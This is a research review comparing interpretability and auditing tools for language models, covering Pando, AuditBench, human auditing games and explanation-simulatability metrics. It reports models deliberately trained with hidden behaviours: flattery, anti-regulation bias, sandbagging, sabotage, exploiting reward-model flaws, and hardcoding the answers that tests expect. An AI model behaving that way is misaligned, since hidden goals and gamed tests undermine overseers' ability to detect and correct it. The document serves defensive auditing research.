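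Ten queries are too few to determine a depth-four rule, whatever the tool reveals about fields. If the tree's 16 endpoints are equally common, ten random inputs reach between seven and eight of them on average. A reader who knew every field and threshold would still have to guess the answers at the rest, and would be right about 74 per cent of the time overall. In the experiment, RelP's reader reached 60.8 per cent at this depth and the no-tool reader reached 57.2 per cent.

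### From three queries to fifty

Zhong and colleagues repeated the comparison with 3, 5, 10, 20 and 50 queries. With three queries, RelP beats the no-tool reader by 10.1 to 10.3 points when explanations are missing or misleading. As queries are added, every method improves and the gaps narrow, but the ranking of the tools stays much the same. Much of RelP's benefit therefore seems to come from making up for a shortage of examples, so an auditor who can run the model as often as they like would need it less.

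The sweep varies both the number of answers a reader sees and the amount of tool output. Each tool produces output for every query, so a reader with fifty queries gets almost seventeen times as many RelP scores as a reader with three. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could show fifty answers but attach the tool's output to only three of them. The no-tool reader receives only the answers, yet the gap narrows as queries are added, which suggests that the extra answers matter more than the extra scores.

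### What the scores track

A tool might fail because its output contains nothing useful or because GPT-5.1 cannot find the useful part. To distinguish these cases, Zhong and colleagues removed GPT-5.1 from the test and reduced several tools' output to one number per field per query. This number is the field's total score for gradient methods and the score given to the field's name for the logit lens. For SAEs, it is based on features whose descriptions mention the field. They then examined what makes these numbers vary across 80 car-buying models, using the five fields with two possible values.

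The calculation adds possible causes one at a time and records how much more of the variance each one explains. It starts with the field's identity, because "condition" might always score higher than "colour", whatever the model's rule. It then adds the field's value, such as new or used. Finally, it adds whether the field is in the model's rule, which is the only one of the three that shows how this model decides.

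| Tool | Which field it is | Added by its value | Added by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3.4% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
| Gradients | 5.3% | 2.0% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| SAE, features ranked by distinctiveness | 32.9% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| SAE, features ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The logit lens numbers depend mostly on which field they describe, so they would look similar for a model that buys only used cars and one that buys only fuel-efficient cars. RelP's numbers depend mostly on the rule. The SAE tool in the main comparison, which ranks features by gradient, shows neither pattern because its descriptions hardly ever mention the fields.

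A second test leads to the same conclusion. For each of the ten fields, the researchers calculated how often a score from a model that uses the field exceeds a score from a model that does not. Chance would give 50 per cent. RelP averages 90 per cent and gradients 85, while the logit lens and every version of the SAE tool tested are at 50 or 51.

These tests come closer to matching signal size than the main comparison does, because every tool supplies the same quantity of numbers. RelP still performs best, so its advantage does not depend on giving the reader more material. But reducing every tool's output to a score per field favours tools that already produce one. A clue spread over several SAE features whose descriptions don't name a field would be lost, although GPT-5.1 could have noticed it in the full output.

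### What equal queries leave unequal

The signals in the main comparison differ greatly in length. For ten queries, the prefilled explanations total at most 100 tokens. RelP and gradients give 100 field scores, ten averages, and a score for each input token. The logit lens lists the top 50 tokens per query at each of the model's 26 layers, for a total of 13,000 entries. The SAE tool returns about 20 described features per query at each layer, or about 5,200 descriptions. The circuit traces were so long that Zhong and colleagues filtered them for relevance and cut them to about 200,000 tokens to fit GPT-5.1's limit.

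The longest signal produced the lowest accuracy in two of the three conditions, so more disclosure cannot explain why RelP beat the other white-box tools. Length could still have hurt the other tools by burying useful entries. Zhong and colleagues tested one SAE variant with and without a filter that kept only descriptions containing relevant words, reducing the features per query from about 520 to about 137. Accuracy without explanations was 73.6 per cent with the filter and 72.3 per cent without it, well within the margin of error. Together with the chance-level scores in the test without a reader, this suggests length was not the main problem.

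An automated search for a better tool also produced shorter signals. Over about 25 hours, the coding agent Claude Code tried 78 variants, starting from a combination of gradients and prefilling. Its final version shows the reader the top four fields for each query instead of all ten, and ten tokens of prefilled explanation instead of twenty. On car-buying models it scored 82.7 per cent, against 80.7 for RelP alone. Several other changes contributed to that score, so shortening the signals may not have helped.

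**Prior knowledge.** One baseline in the benchmark does not use a language model as its reader. It generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards any that do not match the ten known answers, and takes a vote of the remaining trees on each new input. Its design includes the information that the rule is a tree with at most four levels, which GPT-5.1 does not receive. Its accuracy is 77.1 per cent without explanations, 76.3 with faithful ones and 78.5 with misleading ones. These scores are 2.6, 3.1 and 0.2 points below RelP's.

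Tree voting scores 2.1 to 3.5 points higher than the no-tool reader, which has the same ten answers. Knowing the form of the rule and having a program to search for it therefore produced a gain 45 to 95 per cent as large as RelP's, depending on the condition. The form of the rule can be stated in one sentence, but a count of queries or output tokens would not include it. RelP is still clearly better at identifying fields, with an F1 of 78.4 against 68.0 for tree voting without explanations.

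The RelP and gradient outputs also include a note to GPT-5.1 that fields with higher scores are more likely to be part of the rule. The note is accurate for those methods and saves GPT-5.1 from having to work out what the scores mean. The automated search's first variant to beat RelP went further, adding a list of one-field rules, such as "yes at 32 miles per gallon or less", and how many of the ten answers each one fitted. GPT-5.1 could have done most of this work itself, because the thresholds and fits come from the same ten answers. In terms of the theory above, the list adds mainly usable information.

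RelP and gradients need no training, so they apply directly to each fine-tuned model. The SAEs came ready-made from Google's Gemma Scope collection. The benchmark's developers did not retrain them on the fine-tuned models, partly because of cost and partly because they worried that training on relevant data would in effect leak more input–answer pairs. An SAE trained on a model's activations for thousands of car descriptions could reflect thousands of its decisions, while the no-tool reader sees ten. But an SAE made before the rule existed may have no feature for it, so the poor SAE results apply to ready-made SAEs. Testing a retrained SAE fairly would require a baseline with access to the same extra data.

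The code that Zhong and colleagues released sets the budget at about ten forward passes, or runs of the model from input to answer. RelP and gradients also need a backward pass for each query, which typically takes about twice as much computing as a forward pass. If the budget were matched on computing instead, RelP with ten queries would be compared with a no-tool reader with roughly thirty. RelP's lead would then be smaller, because the no-tool reader improves with more queries.

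### How far the results carry over

Zhong and colleagues caution that their models are small, their rules are artificial, and every relevant fact appears in the input under its own name. Naming every fact favors attribution methods, which score words and so do well when each deciding factor is a word or a number. In a real audit, the deciding factor might be a tone, an implied intention or a combination of facts that no single word expresses. They argue that the failures are more informative than the successes, because a tool that cannot beat the no-tool reader in such a simple setting is unlikely to succeed in a harder one.

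A later replication weakens that argument for at least one tool. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) took 80 of the car-buying models trained without explanations and made a second version of each, with the same rule but a different training method. The original training had damaged the models' general abilities, reducing their scores on a test of chat quality to 86 per cent of the starting model's. The new method, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, did less damage. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most.

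In one case, a depth-three rule depended heavily on whether the car was a BMW or a Toyota. With the logit lens on the original model, the reader proposed a rule about price alone in four runs out of five, with 56 per cent accuracy. On the retrained model, the reader proposed a rule with both brand and price in four runs out of five, and accuracy rose to between 74 and 77 per cent. The ten inputs and answers were the same for both models. The correlation across all 80 models means that some of the logit lens's failure in Pando may be due to how the models were made, but it does not show that the logit lens would overtake RelP. Zhong and colleagues had tried mixing general text into the training data, which did not help the weaker tools, but they had not tried a different training method.

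Wang and colleagues found that results can vary more between repeated runs than between tools. With the same RelP scores for the same depth-three model, five runs of the reader produced accuracies from 47 to 87 per cent. A comparison on a handful of models could therefore rank the tools in almost any order, even if it matched their budgets. They also showed that depth is an imperfect measure of difficulty. In half of the 20 depth-two models, a rule about a single field reproduced every decision, because the other field never changed the answer. This complicates claims about which tools cope best with complex rules, though it does not bias comparisons between tools on the same models.

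Karvonen and colleagues point out that training a model narrowly to show a behaviour can affect how well tools detect it. They say it is unclear whether the gains transfer to behaviours that arise naturally.

### Why the reader cannot choose its queries

Pando's reader must work with ten random inputs. A human auditor would probably choose the inputs, for instance by changing one field at a time to see whether the answer flips. Claude Code proposed this during the automated search, and the researchers told it that new or altered inputs were not allowed. Fixed inputs make the comparison clean, but a tool whose main use is to suggest what to ask next gets no credit for doing so.

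The developers have considered letting each reader choose its own prompts within a budget, but have held back because the result would then depend partly on how well the reader chooses. A reader with a weak tool and a good strategy could beat one with a strong tool and a poor strategy, and the experimenter would have trouble telling why. Zhong and colleagues nevertheless name adaptive queries as a natural next step, especially for deeper trees, where random inputs often miss informative branches.

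In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues gave an auditing agent a budget of 15 turns to look for planted biases in medical models. Sending the model a prompt used one turn and calling a white-box tool used two, a ratio the researchers chose themselves. The instructions encouraged the agent to use most or all of the budget, but the agent without white-box tools used an average of 3.4 turns and never ran out. Because the limit was so far above actual use, the number of turns a tool call used could hardly affect the result, and the agent's decision about when to stop determined how much evidence it had.

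## Open-ended audits in which tools get unequal resources

In practice, an auditor chooses what to ask, which tools to use and when to stop, but Pando's reader can't make any of these choices. AuditBench, a benchmark Sheshadri and colleagues released in February 2026, tests tools under these freer conditions. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation, while others need a trigger. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, and another casts doubt on AI regulation when someone mentions a specific law. The models rarely disclose these behaviours when asked.

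The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions one model, keeps notes and then submits up to ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counts the run as a success if any guess matches the true behaviour. The default agent can only chat with the model under study. Sheshadri and colleagues compared it with agents that each had one additional tool, for a total of 13 configurations. They ran each configuration 16 times on every model, which came to 896 runs per configuration.

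### What the budget leaves out

A run ends when the agent has written 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, and queries to the model under study have no separate limit. The tools therefore supply very different amounts of material.

| Tool | Inputs given to the model under study | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| Chat (always available) | Messages from the agent | One reply per message |
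| Prefilling | Messages from the agent, plus the opening words of the reply | One reply per message |
| User sampling | A conversation set up by the agent | A message the model writes in the user's place |
| Text completion | A piece of raw text from the agent | A continuation, 200 tokens by default |
| Scaffolded versions of the previous three | 20 or 100 inputs per call, written by an auxiliary model | Every input with its output, up to 128 tokens each |
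| Petri | About 318 conversations, run in advance from 106 standard instructions | 50 summaries, and full transcripts on request |
| Steering (two versions) | Messages from the agent | A normal reply and a steered reply of up to 100 tokens |
| SAE | 50 fixed prompts | Descriptions of up to 50 features per token, after filtering |
| Logit lens | The same 50 prompts | Words the model favours at an intermediate layer, where these differ strongly from its final choice |
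| Activation oracle | The same 50 prompts | Five descriptions per token |

Petri is an automated auditor that turns short instructions into conversations of up to 15 turns. A judge model scores each conversation for concerning and bizarre behaviour, and the agent receives the 50 highest-scoring ones. Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations to push its replies in some direction, and one of the two versions of steering pushes them towards honesty.

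Sheshadri and colleagues cap the length of single replies but don't report the total length of any tool's output, so it can only be estimated roughly. One large call to a scaffolded tool can return 100 outputs of 128 tokens, or 12,800 tokens from the model under study, and the agent writes little more than a short hint to make it. If the agent instead chats with the model and uses 250 tokens on each message, including its thinking and notes, it uses up its entire token allowance after 100 replies. Petri's 318 conversations can total 4,770 turns, none of which count against that allowance.

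The SAE and the activation oracle use few queries but can produce far more text. If each of the 50 prompts is 30 tokens long, the oracle writes 7,500 descriptions and the SAE lists 75,000 features before filtering. Ranking the tools by number of queries would therefore give a very different order from ranking them by signal size, and no single correction for "more information" could make them equal.

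The tools also differ in how much control they give the agent. The 50 fixed prompts are general questions about the model itself, such as what it is not allowed to say, and the agent cannot replace them. If the agent suspects a bias towards Russia, which is one of the 14 behaviours, it cannot ask for the SAE features on a question about Russian foreign policy. It also cannot ask the oracle about its suspicion, because the oracle always answers the same default question. With a scaffolded tool, the agent can include its suspicion in the hint and receive a hundred outputs on that subject.

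### Which tools helped, and on which models

The three scaffolded tools did best. Agents with scaffolded text completion found the hidden behaviour in 58.0 per cent of runs, those with scaffolded user sampling in 53.2 per cent and those with scaffolded prefilling in 51.6 per cent. The default agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent. Without scaffolding, the same three tools scored between 34.5 and 35.0 per cent, so they added nothing to ordinary chat. Agents with Petri's summaries scored 30.9 per cent, and those with honesty steering came last with 22.3 per cent. (In their March announcement, Sheshadri and colleagues gave about 37 per cent for the default agent. They later corrected an error in some models' training data and repeated the experiments.)

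These averages hide large differences between models. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations, and the other half from invented documents that describe the behaviour. Each half contains 14 models that are easier to question and 14 that are harder. Scaffolded text completion, which has a model continue a document, reached 86.6 and 82.6 per cent on the two document-trained groups. Since its overall average was 58.0, it must have scored about 31 per cent on the conversation-trained models. Its lead therefore comes mostly from the document-trained models. On the harder conversation-trained models, no tool beat the default agent by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve did worse.

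The performance of white-box tools depends on training in a similar way. On the easier document-trained models, the five white-box tools averaged 46.9 per cent, against 40.2 for the default agent. On the easier conversation-trained models, the two averages were within a point. On the harder models, the white-box tools were 3.5 points behind with document training and 3.8 behind with conversation training. Because the four groups are the same size, these gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss, and the other four white-box tools must have averaged about three points above the default agent.

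Tuning may have contributed to the white-box gains. Sheshadri and colleagues used 12 of the models to choose settings such as steering strength and the SAE feature filter, and the main results include those models. All 12 are among the easier models, six trained on documents and six on conversations. Tuning probably doesn't explain all of the gains, because the white-box tools gave almost no improvement on the easier conversation-trained models.

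The best example of an SAE helping comes from one of the 12 models used for tuning, the easier document-trained model that opposes AI regulation. The default agent succeeded in one of 16 runs on this model, and the agent with the SAE succeeded in eight. The SAE listed features about AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to question the model about AI policy until the bias showed. Other tools helped more, with success in 14 runs for the activation oracle and 15 each for scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion. The SAE still helped by suggesting what to ask next, a benefit that Pando's design rules out.

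### More queries or better ones

The scaffolded tools may have performed better because they ran more queries or because their queries were better chosen. Agents rarely used the plain tools, which suggests that quantity mattered. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never called it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that agents often used even a productive tool only five to ten times before going back to chat. A single large call to a scaffolded tool returns ten to twenty times as many outputs.

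Work on an earlier model with a hidden objective also shows that effort alone can raise success. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an investigator agent found the objective in 13 per cent of single runs, and pooling the findings of many parallel runs with the same tools raised the rate to 42 per cent. If runs were independent and a judge could always recognise a correct finding, four runs would give a 43 per cent success rate.

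But quantity alone cannot explain the AuditBench results. Petri probably ran more queries than any other tool and did worse than plain chat. Honesty steering returns two replies for every message and came last. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern high-stakes sabotage, which has little to do with most of the 14 behaviours, so many of its queries tested for the wrong thing.

The agents also often chose poor inputs. When they could write the opening words of a reply, they tended to pick words the model would probably have produced anyway, which reveals little. Evidence from human auditors suggests that better choices can help a great deal. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people looked for failures in an AI model with and without an AI assistant that suggested scenarios. With the assistant, the share of their attempts that succeeded rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, without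 a comparable rise in the number of attempts. Not everyone benefited, since 35 of the 71 never succeeded in either condition.

In AuditBench's scaffolding, the auxiliary model that writes the inputs is Claude Haiku 4.5, the same model as the investigator, so any improvement in the queries did not come from a more capable model. It may have come from the instructions. The prefilling instructions include tips on which openings work well, while those for user sampling give hardly any advice beyond asking for variety. Scaffolding still raised success by about 18 points for user sampling and 17 for prefilling, so expert tips seem less important than having many varied inputs.

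The data cannot show whether the advantage comes from the number of outputs or the variety of inputs, because every scaffolded call supplies both. The agent chooses how many inputs to use in each call, from 20 to 100, so comparing small calls with large ones would also reflect its reasons for choosing. Two further configurations would help separate the two explanations. In one, the auxiliary model would write only as many inputs as an agent with the plain tool usually sends. In the other, the plain tool would run each of the agent's own inputs repeatedly until it had produced a hundred outputs. If the first configuration kept most of the advantage, the main cause would be the choice of inputs, and if the second did, it would be the number of outputs.

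The hint also complicates the comparison because it lets the agent direct a whole batch of inputs at its current suspicion, which none of the tools with fixed prompts allow. Testing a scaffolded tool without the hint would show how much this matters.

### The tool-to-agent gap

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an investigator agent. They collected a fixed set of outputs from each tool and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 for ten guesses about the model's behaviour based on those outputs alone. In a second test, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 the true behaviour and asked it to judge whether each output would put an auditor on the right track. A tool passed on a given model if Sonnet judged that at least a tenth of its outputs would. Some tools that did well in these static tests failed to help the agent, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

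The static tests do not equalise resources either. Most tools supply 50 outputs, but Petri's 50 are the highest-scoring of about 318. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle are run on a single prompt, "What is your goal?", instead of the usual 50. The logit lens supplies 16 outputs, so it passes with two good ones, while a tool with 50 needs five. For text completion, all 50 outputs continue the single word "Dear". This gives the reader many outputs without any choice of inputs, but the reader cannot follow up on what it sees, so the result is not comparable with an agent's score.

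Part of the gap arises because agents do not use the tools they have. Where scaffolded text completion reliably revealed a document-trained model's behaviour, agents with plain text completion succeeded in only about 15 per cent of runs. The plain version could draw out the same kind of text, but the agent had to think of suitable openings and keep trying them.

Extra material can also make an agent do worse than it would with chat alone. Petri's summaries raised agents' successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 runs on the model that defers to users even when they are wrong, but lowered them from 60 to 37 on the model that withholds information to protect animals. Agents that read the summaries questioned the model about a third as often as the default agent did. Half of them used those questions to test ideas taken from Petri, such as a drive for self-preservation, which the default agent almost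 never considered.

Unlike an ideal reader, AuditBench's agent has limited reading ability and a writing allowance. The summaries it receives don't count toward that allowance, but any tokens it uses on a false lead are unavailable for a better one. Honesty steering adds false leads because steered models often output confessions to faults they do not have. On the easier document-trained models, agents with honesty steering scored 11 points below the default agent, and those with Petri scored 5 below.

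Agents may not reach the right conclusion even when they have relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returns only the answers the tests expect. For this model, the SAE listed a feature about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code but did not check for the cheating. For another model, Petri's summaries plainly described growing enthusiasm as a conversation continues, but agents mistook this for flattery. An agent has to work out the answer from many possibilities, so it may misread evidence that a judge who knows the answer can recognize as relevant.

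A low score in AuditBench can mean that a tool's signal contains little useful information, that the agent misread it, or that the agent hardly used the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found the raw output of white-box tools too long and noisy for agents to use directly, so they added several filtering stages for the SAE and the oracle. They expect a tool's packaging to matter less as agents become more capable.

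### Equal resources or each tool at its best

Zhong and colleagues criticise AuditBench for not limiting black-box queries and not controlling what models reveal about themselves, which leaves it open to the elicitation confounder. The results partly support this objection, because chat alone reliably exposes flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, leaving other tools little room to improve on it.

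Pando also criticizes AuditBench for not controlling the tools' resources, since Petri has a large budget while the SAE is limited to 50 fixed prompts. The resources are indeed unequal, but Petri still scored below the default agent. The criticism applies more strongly to the scaffolded tools, because they won and had both more queries and more control over those queries.

The developers accept that such a design may be justified for practical purposes. A company checking a model before release wants to find problems, so it has no reason to stop a productive method after 50 prompts because another tool had only 50. It would also combine tools. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's audit process on five models. A person working with an automated agent identified all three that had been trained to sabotage the company,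 and wrongly accused neither of the other two. Someone choosing an audit process cares more about whether the whole process succeeds than about how much each part contributed.

This argument supports giving every tool the resources it works best with, which AuditBench did not do. An SAE is more useful when the auditor can choose the text it analyses, and an activation oracle is designed to answer specific questions, but AuditBench's agents could not choose the text or ask the questions. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that further work on the tools would probably improve the agents' results. Their ranking therefore applies to the tools as they packaged them, and it could change if the agents could direct the white-box tools as freely as the scaffolded ones.

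Limiting every tool to the same ten inputs, as in Pando, also has a drawback, because it removes the main advantage of a tool that can make a hundred useful queries cheaply. An equal query budget is useful for testing whether a tool reveals something that the same queries alone would not. An auditor deciding which tool to use would do better to allow the same money or working time for each one, without fixing how it is spent.

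### Human auditing games

AuditBench grew out of auditing games, in which people investigate a model without knowing what its makers have hidden in it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams different kinds of access to the same model. Its hidden objective was to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. Three teams found the objective.

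The game had too few teams to measure how much any kind of access helped. Teams differ in skill and in the ideas they try first. If the one failure had been random, each team would have had a one in four chance of being the one that failed. Even a perfect match between narrower access and failure would therefore be weak evidence that access was the cause.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, instead changed one team's access between two phases. But the phases had different time limits (160 and 80 person-hours), and the team started the second phase with what it had learned in the first.

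An audit game with human players is hard to repeat because people who know the answer cannot investigate the same model again. Sheshadri and colleagues give this as a reason for using agents, which can start each run with no memory of the last. Agents also make it practical to repeat an audit while changing one resource at a time, such as the number of queries or the choice of prompts.

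## Experiments in which a language model predicts another model's answers

Prediction experiments remove the choices that affect an auditing agent's score by giving a language model a fixed signal and a fixed question about what another model will answer. The experimenter can count every word the predicting model saw, so it is fairly easy to check whether longer explanations do better because they are longer. It is harder to tell whether a successful explanation describes the other model, because the predicting model can often get the answer right by solving the task itself, and an explanation can help it do so without revealing anything about the other model.

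### Six formats for one reader

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, by Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth, puts several kinds of explanation into English and gives them all to the same reader, GPT-5-mini. Hong and Roth formed 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages that includes some questions the passages do not answer. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A target model answers one question, and the researchers obtain an explanation of that answer. The reader then predicts the target's answer to the other question, including whether the target will say that the passage has no answer. The gain is the increase, in percentage points, in exactly correct predictions when the reader has the explanation.

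The three targets are Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, all small open models. Four of the six formats start from MExGen, an attribution method that alters parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. In three of them, a fixed template quotes the top-ranked sentence, the top-ranked word, or both. For the fourth, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the sentence and the word as one fluent sentence. The target itself writes the other two formats, a justification after its answer and a chain of thought before it.

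These are the results for Llama-3-8B, with the gain divided by the average length.

| Explanation | Average words | Gain (points) | Gain per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 31.3 | +24.0 | 0.77 |
| Top sentence | 36.4 | +16.9 | 0.47 |
| Top sentence and top word | 45.4 | +8.9 | 0.20 |
| Justification after the answer | 26.0 | +3.2 | 0.12 |
| Rewritten sentence | 30.5 | +1.7 | 0.05 |
| Top word | 10.0 | −0.3 | −0.03 |

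The division makes sense only if the lengths and gains come from the same setting, and Hong and Roth also tested explanations that quote two or three sentences. The gains come from explanations that quote only the highest-ranked item, and the template's wording shows that the lengths do too. The top-word template has nine words without the quoted word, so an average length of exactly 10.00 means that one word is quoted. The combined format is exactly 9.00 words longer than the top-sentence format, which is the length of its additional sentence with one word filled in.

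Length does not explain this ranking. The chain of thought and the rewritten sentence differ in length by less than one word on average, but their gains differ by 22 points. The combined format repeats the whole top-sentence explanation and adds nine words, but gains about half as much as that explanation alone. Longer formats tend to score higher (the rank correlation is 0.71), but with only six formats this is weak evidence. Ranking the formats by gain per word gives the same order as ranking them by gain.

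An ideal reader would have ignored the nine extra words if they were no help, but GPT-5-mini scored lower with them. When Hong and Roth repeated the Llama test with DeepSeek-R1 as the reader, the top sentence and the combined format each gained 3.9 points, and the chain of thought gained 17.9. The penalty for the extra words was therefore specific to GPT-5-mini, as was most of the top sentence's gain.

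The rewritten sentence scored surprisingly poorly, given that the rewriter started from the same evidence as the combined format. One of the paper's examples suggests a reason. The quoted sentence says that the engineer Arthur Woolf invented a method in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The question was about the patent, and the rewritten version mentions only the patent, so it would not help a reader answer another question about 1804. Hong and Roth conclude that fluency does not guarantee usefulness. The example also suggests that the quoted sentences may have helped by supplying facts from the passage.

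### How much of the gain is about the target model

The prompts printed in the paper give GPT-5-mini both questions and the target's answer to one of them, but not the passage, which the paper's formal description includes. If GPT-5-mini never saw the passage, every quoted sentence gave it new information about the text the target was reading.

Another example fits that interpretation. The reader had to predict the target's answer to a question about when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, it predicted 1890. With the target's chain of thought, it correctly predicted that the target would find no answer. The chain of thought included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, founded in 1263. Anyone who had read the passage could have supplied that fact.

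Hong and Roth tested how much of the gain depends on the target by swapping chains of thought between models, so that the reader predicted one model's answers using another model's reasoning. Within each row of the table, the target is the same.

| Target whose answers the reader predicts | With Llama's reasoning | With Mistral's reasoning | With Qwen's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | +24.0 | +19.0 | +22.8 |
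| Mistral-7B | +16.3 | +18.4 | +17.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +20.1 | +21.8 | +22.3 |

The paper compares the 24.0-point gain from Llama's reasoning on Llama itself with the 18.2-point average gain from the same reasoning on Mistral and Qwen. That comparison exaggerates how much of the gain is specific to Llama, because gains on Mistral and Qwen are smaller even with their own reasoning. For the same target, another model's reasoning gives 87 per cent of the gain from the target's own reasoning for Llama, 92 per cent for Mistral and 94 per cent for Qwen. Using the target's own reasoning adds only 3.1, 1.5 and 1.3 points respectively.

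Most of the chain of thought's advantage therefore comes from information that another model could have provided. Some of that information may still concern the target, since the three models could share habits, such as a tendency to say that a passage has no answer. The swap cannot separate shared habits from facts about the passage. Hong and Roth also ran the swap only for chains of thought. If more than about three points of the top sentence's 16.9-point gain were specific to Llama, the top sentence would provide more information specific to Llama than the chain of thought does, reversing the ranking.

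For sentences, they used a different control and replaced the top-ranked sentence with one chosen at random. The gain for Llama fell from 16.9 points to an average of 4.5 over three random draws. The two kinds of explanation should be similar in length, so this is close to a length-matched comparison. About a quarter of the gain came from seeing any sentence, and the rest depended on which sentence was shown.

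However, choosing a good sentence may not require access to the model. MExGen's top sentence will often be the one that contains the answer, which a person could find by searching the passage. That sentence may also help with the other question, because SQuAD's unanswerable questions were written to resemble answerable ones. A fairer baseline would quote the sentence containing the target's answer without running any attribution method.

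Adding sentences made less difference than choosing them well. Quoting three sentences instead of one raised the average gain across the three targets from 13.8 to 16.9 points. Most of that rise came from Mistral, where the gain went from 9.9 to 16.4, while for Llama it went from 16.9 to 17.7. The quoted sentence averages about 29 words, so an explanation with three would have roughly 95 words if the others are as long. For Llama, then, about 60 extra words added less than a point, and the gain was still six points below that from a 31-word chain of thought. In the combined format, quoting more sentences and words did not help.

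Hong and Roth also tested what a model learns from explanations when it cannot consult them later. They trained two copies of a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, to imitate each target. One copy learned from the target's answers and the other from its answers and explanations. At test time, both copies saw the passage and a new question, but no explanation. Learning from Llama's chains of thought raised agreement with Llama by 15.3 points, while learning from its top sentences lowered it by 1.0. For Mistral, chains of thought added 3.3 points, less than the 4.3 from justifications written after the answer.

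The sentence explanations thus helped only when the reader could see them, as one would expect if they mainly supplied text from the passage. The small model did learn something lasting from the chains of thought, but it may not have been specific to Llama. Practice in step-by-step reasoning may have made the small model better at answering questions, and so more likely to agree with any competent target.

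### Giving each type of explanation the same number of tokens

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* fixes the amount of text in advance, whereas Hong and Roth measured lengths after choosing their formats. It covers tasks in which a model compares two texts, such as a claim and a piece of evidence. It tests three types of attribution, which rank single tokens, pairs of tokens with one from each text, and pairs of spans (unbroken stretches of text). Showing the top item of each type would give the reader one token, two tokens or two whole spans.

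Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein therefore count the unique tokens in the top-ranked span pair and go down the other two lists until they have taken the same number of unique tokens from each. If the top pair is "playing a guitar" and "making music", and each word is one token, the single-token explanation consists of the five highest-ranked tokens.

The reader has the same architecture as the target, either BERT or BART, which are both older and smaller language models. The researchers train one reader to predict the target's outputs from inputs with explanations added, and a baseline reader to predict them from the inputs alone. The gain is the difference between the two readers' F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 100. The 12 comparisons cover every combination of two tasks, two models and three attribution techniques.

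When the explanations were symbols placed around the chosen tokens, span pairs gained an average of 4.8 points, single tokens 3.1 and token pairs 3.0. The paper counts span pairs as best in 9 of the 12 comparisons, but its detailed tables show 10. All three types used the same number of unique tokens, so the advantage must come from which tokens the explanation included or how it grouped them.

The way the explanation enters the input also matters. The researchers repeated the test with the same token budget, but copied the chosen tokens to the end of the input instead of marking them in place. Span pairs then led in two of six comparisons with BERT, down from five, and in all six with BART, up from five. They kept the highest average gain, at 4.2 points, but a researcher who tested only BERT with copied text might have picked a different winner.

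An equal number of tokens doesn't give the three types equal capacity either. In an invented example with a 20-token text, a 10-token text and a budget of six tokens, there are 593,775 ways to choose six of the 30 tokens, so a list of single tokens can carry up to about 19 bits even without its ranking. There are only 710 ways to choose one unbroken span from each text with six tokens in total, which allows about 9.5 bits. The span pairs in the experiment did best on average even though single tokens had more capacity under the same budget. One plausible explanation is that the reader can use a phrase more easily than scattered words, which would be a difference in usable information.

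With the same token budget, a different type of explanation does best when the test measures what the target depends on. Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein also masked the chosen tokens and checked whether the target changed its prediction, and single tokens did best in 7 of the 12 comparisons. Spans use part of the budget on connecting words that help a reader follow the phrase but may not influence the target. Sun's 2026 thesis reprints the study with the same results, so it adds no independent evidence, but it describes the conflict between reflecting the model accurately and making sense to people as a central unsolved problem.

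Gains in points are also hard to compare across tasks, because a better baseline leaves less room for improvement. BERT's baseline reader scored 84.7 on SNLI and 80.0 on FEVER. With symbols, the best span-pair gains were 4.2 and 5.2 points, which are almost the same share of the distance to a perfect score (27 and 26 per cent). Using shares helps when comparing tasks, but it doesn't change the ranking of explanations within a task, because they all have the same baseline. It also doesn't adjust for the length of the explanations.

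### Adjusting for leakage

Hase and colleagues turned their correction for leakage into a score in 2020, leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS). For each case, the reader predicts the target's output from the input x alone, from the explanation e alone, and from both together. Write c(x) = 1 if the prediction from the input is correct and 0 if not, and define c(e) and c(x, e) in the same way. An explanation leaks if c(e) = 1. Then:

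LAS₀ = the average of c(x, e) − c(x) over cases where the explanation does not leak

LAS₁ = the average of c(x, e) − c(x) over cases where it does

LAS = ½ (LAS₀ + LAS₁)

Subtracting c(x), the input-only baseline, removes credit for any case the reader could already predict without the explanation. Here x is everything the target saw, so an explanation that quotes the input gives the reader no new text. The same would be true in Hong and Roth's test if GPT-5-mini received the passage in both conditions.

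Leakage-adjusted simulatability (LAS) weights the leaking and non-leaking groups of explanations equally, whatever their sizes, which can reverse the sign of a result. Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and raise accuracy by 20 points, while the other ten mislead the reader and lower it by 30. The average gain across all 100 is 15 points, but LAS is −5.

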